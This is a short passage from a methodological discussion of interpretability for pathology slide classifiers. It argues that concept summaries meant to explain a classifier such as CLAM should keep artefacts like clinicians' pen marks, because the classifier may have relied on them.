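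This creates a conflict between using a summary to describe tissue and using it to explain a base classifier. It makes sense to discard artefacts when describing tissue, as Liu and colleagues did with 12 of their first 125 clusters. But an explanation should keep any artefacts that were in the classifier's input, because they may have affected its predictions. Some of the slides that Qin and colleagues show have blue pen marks from clinicians, which they tell readers to ignore. CLAM may still have used those marks, and five of its ten concepts have no confirmed name. An easy first step would be to check random tiles from those five concepts for ink.
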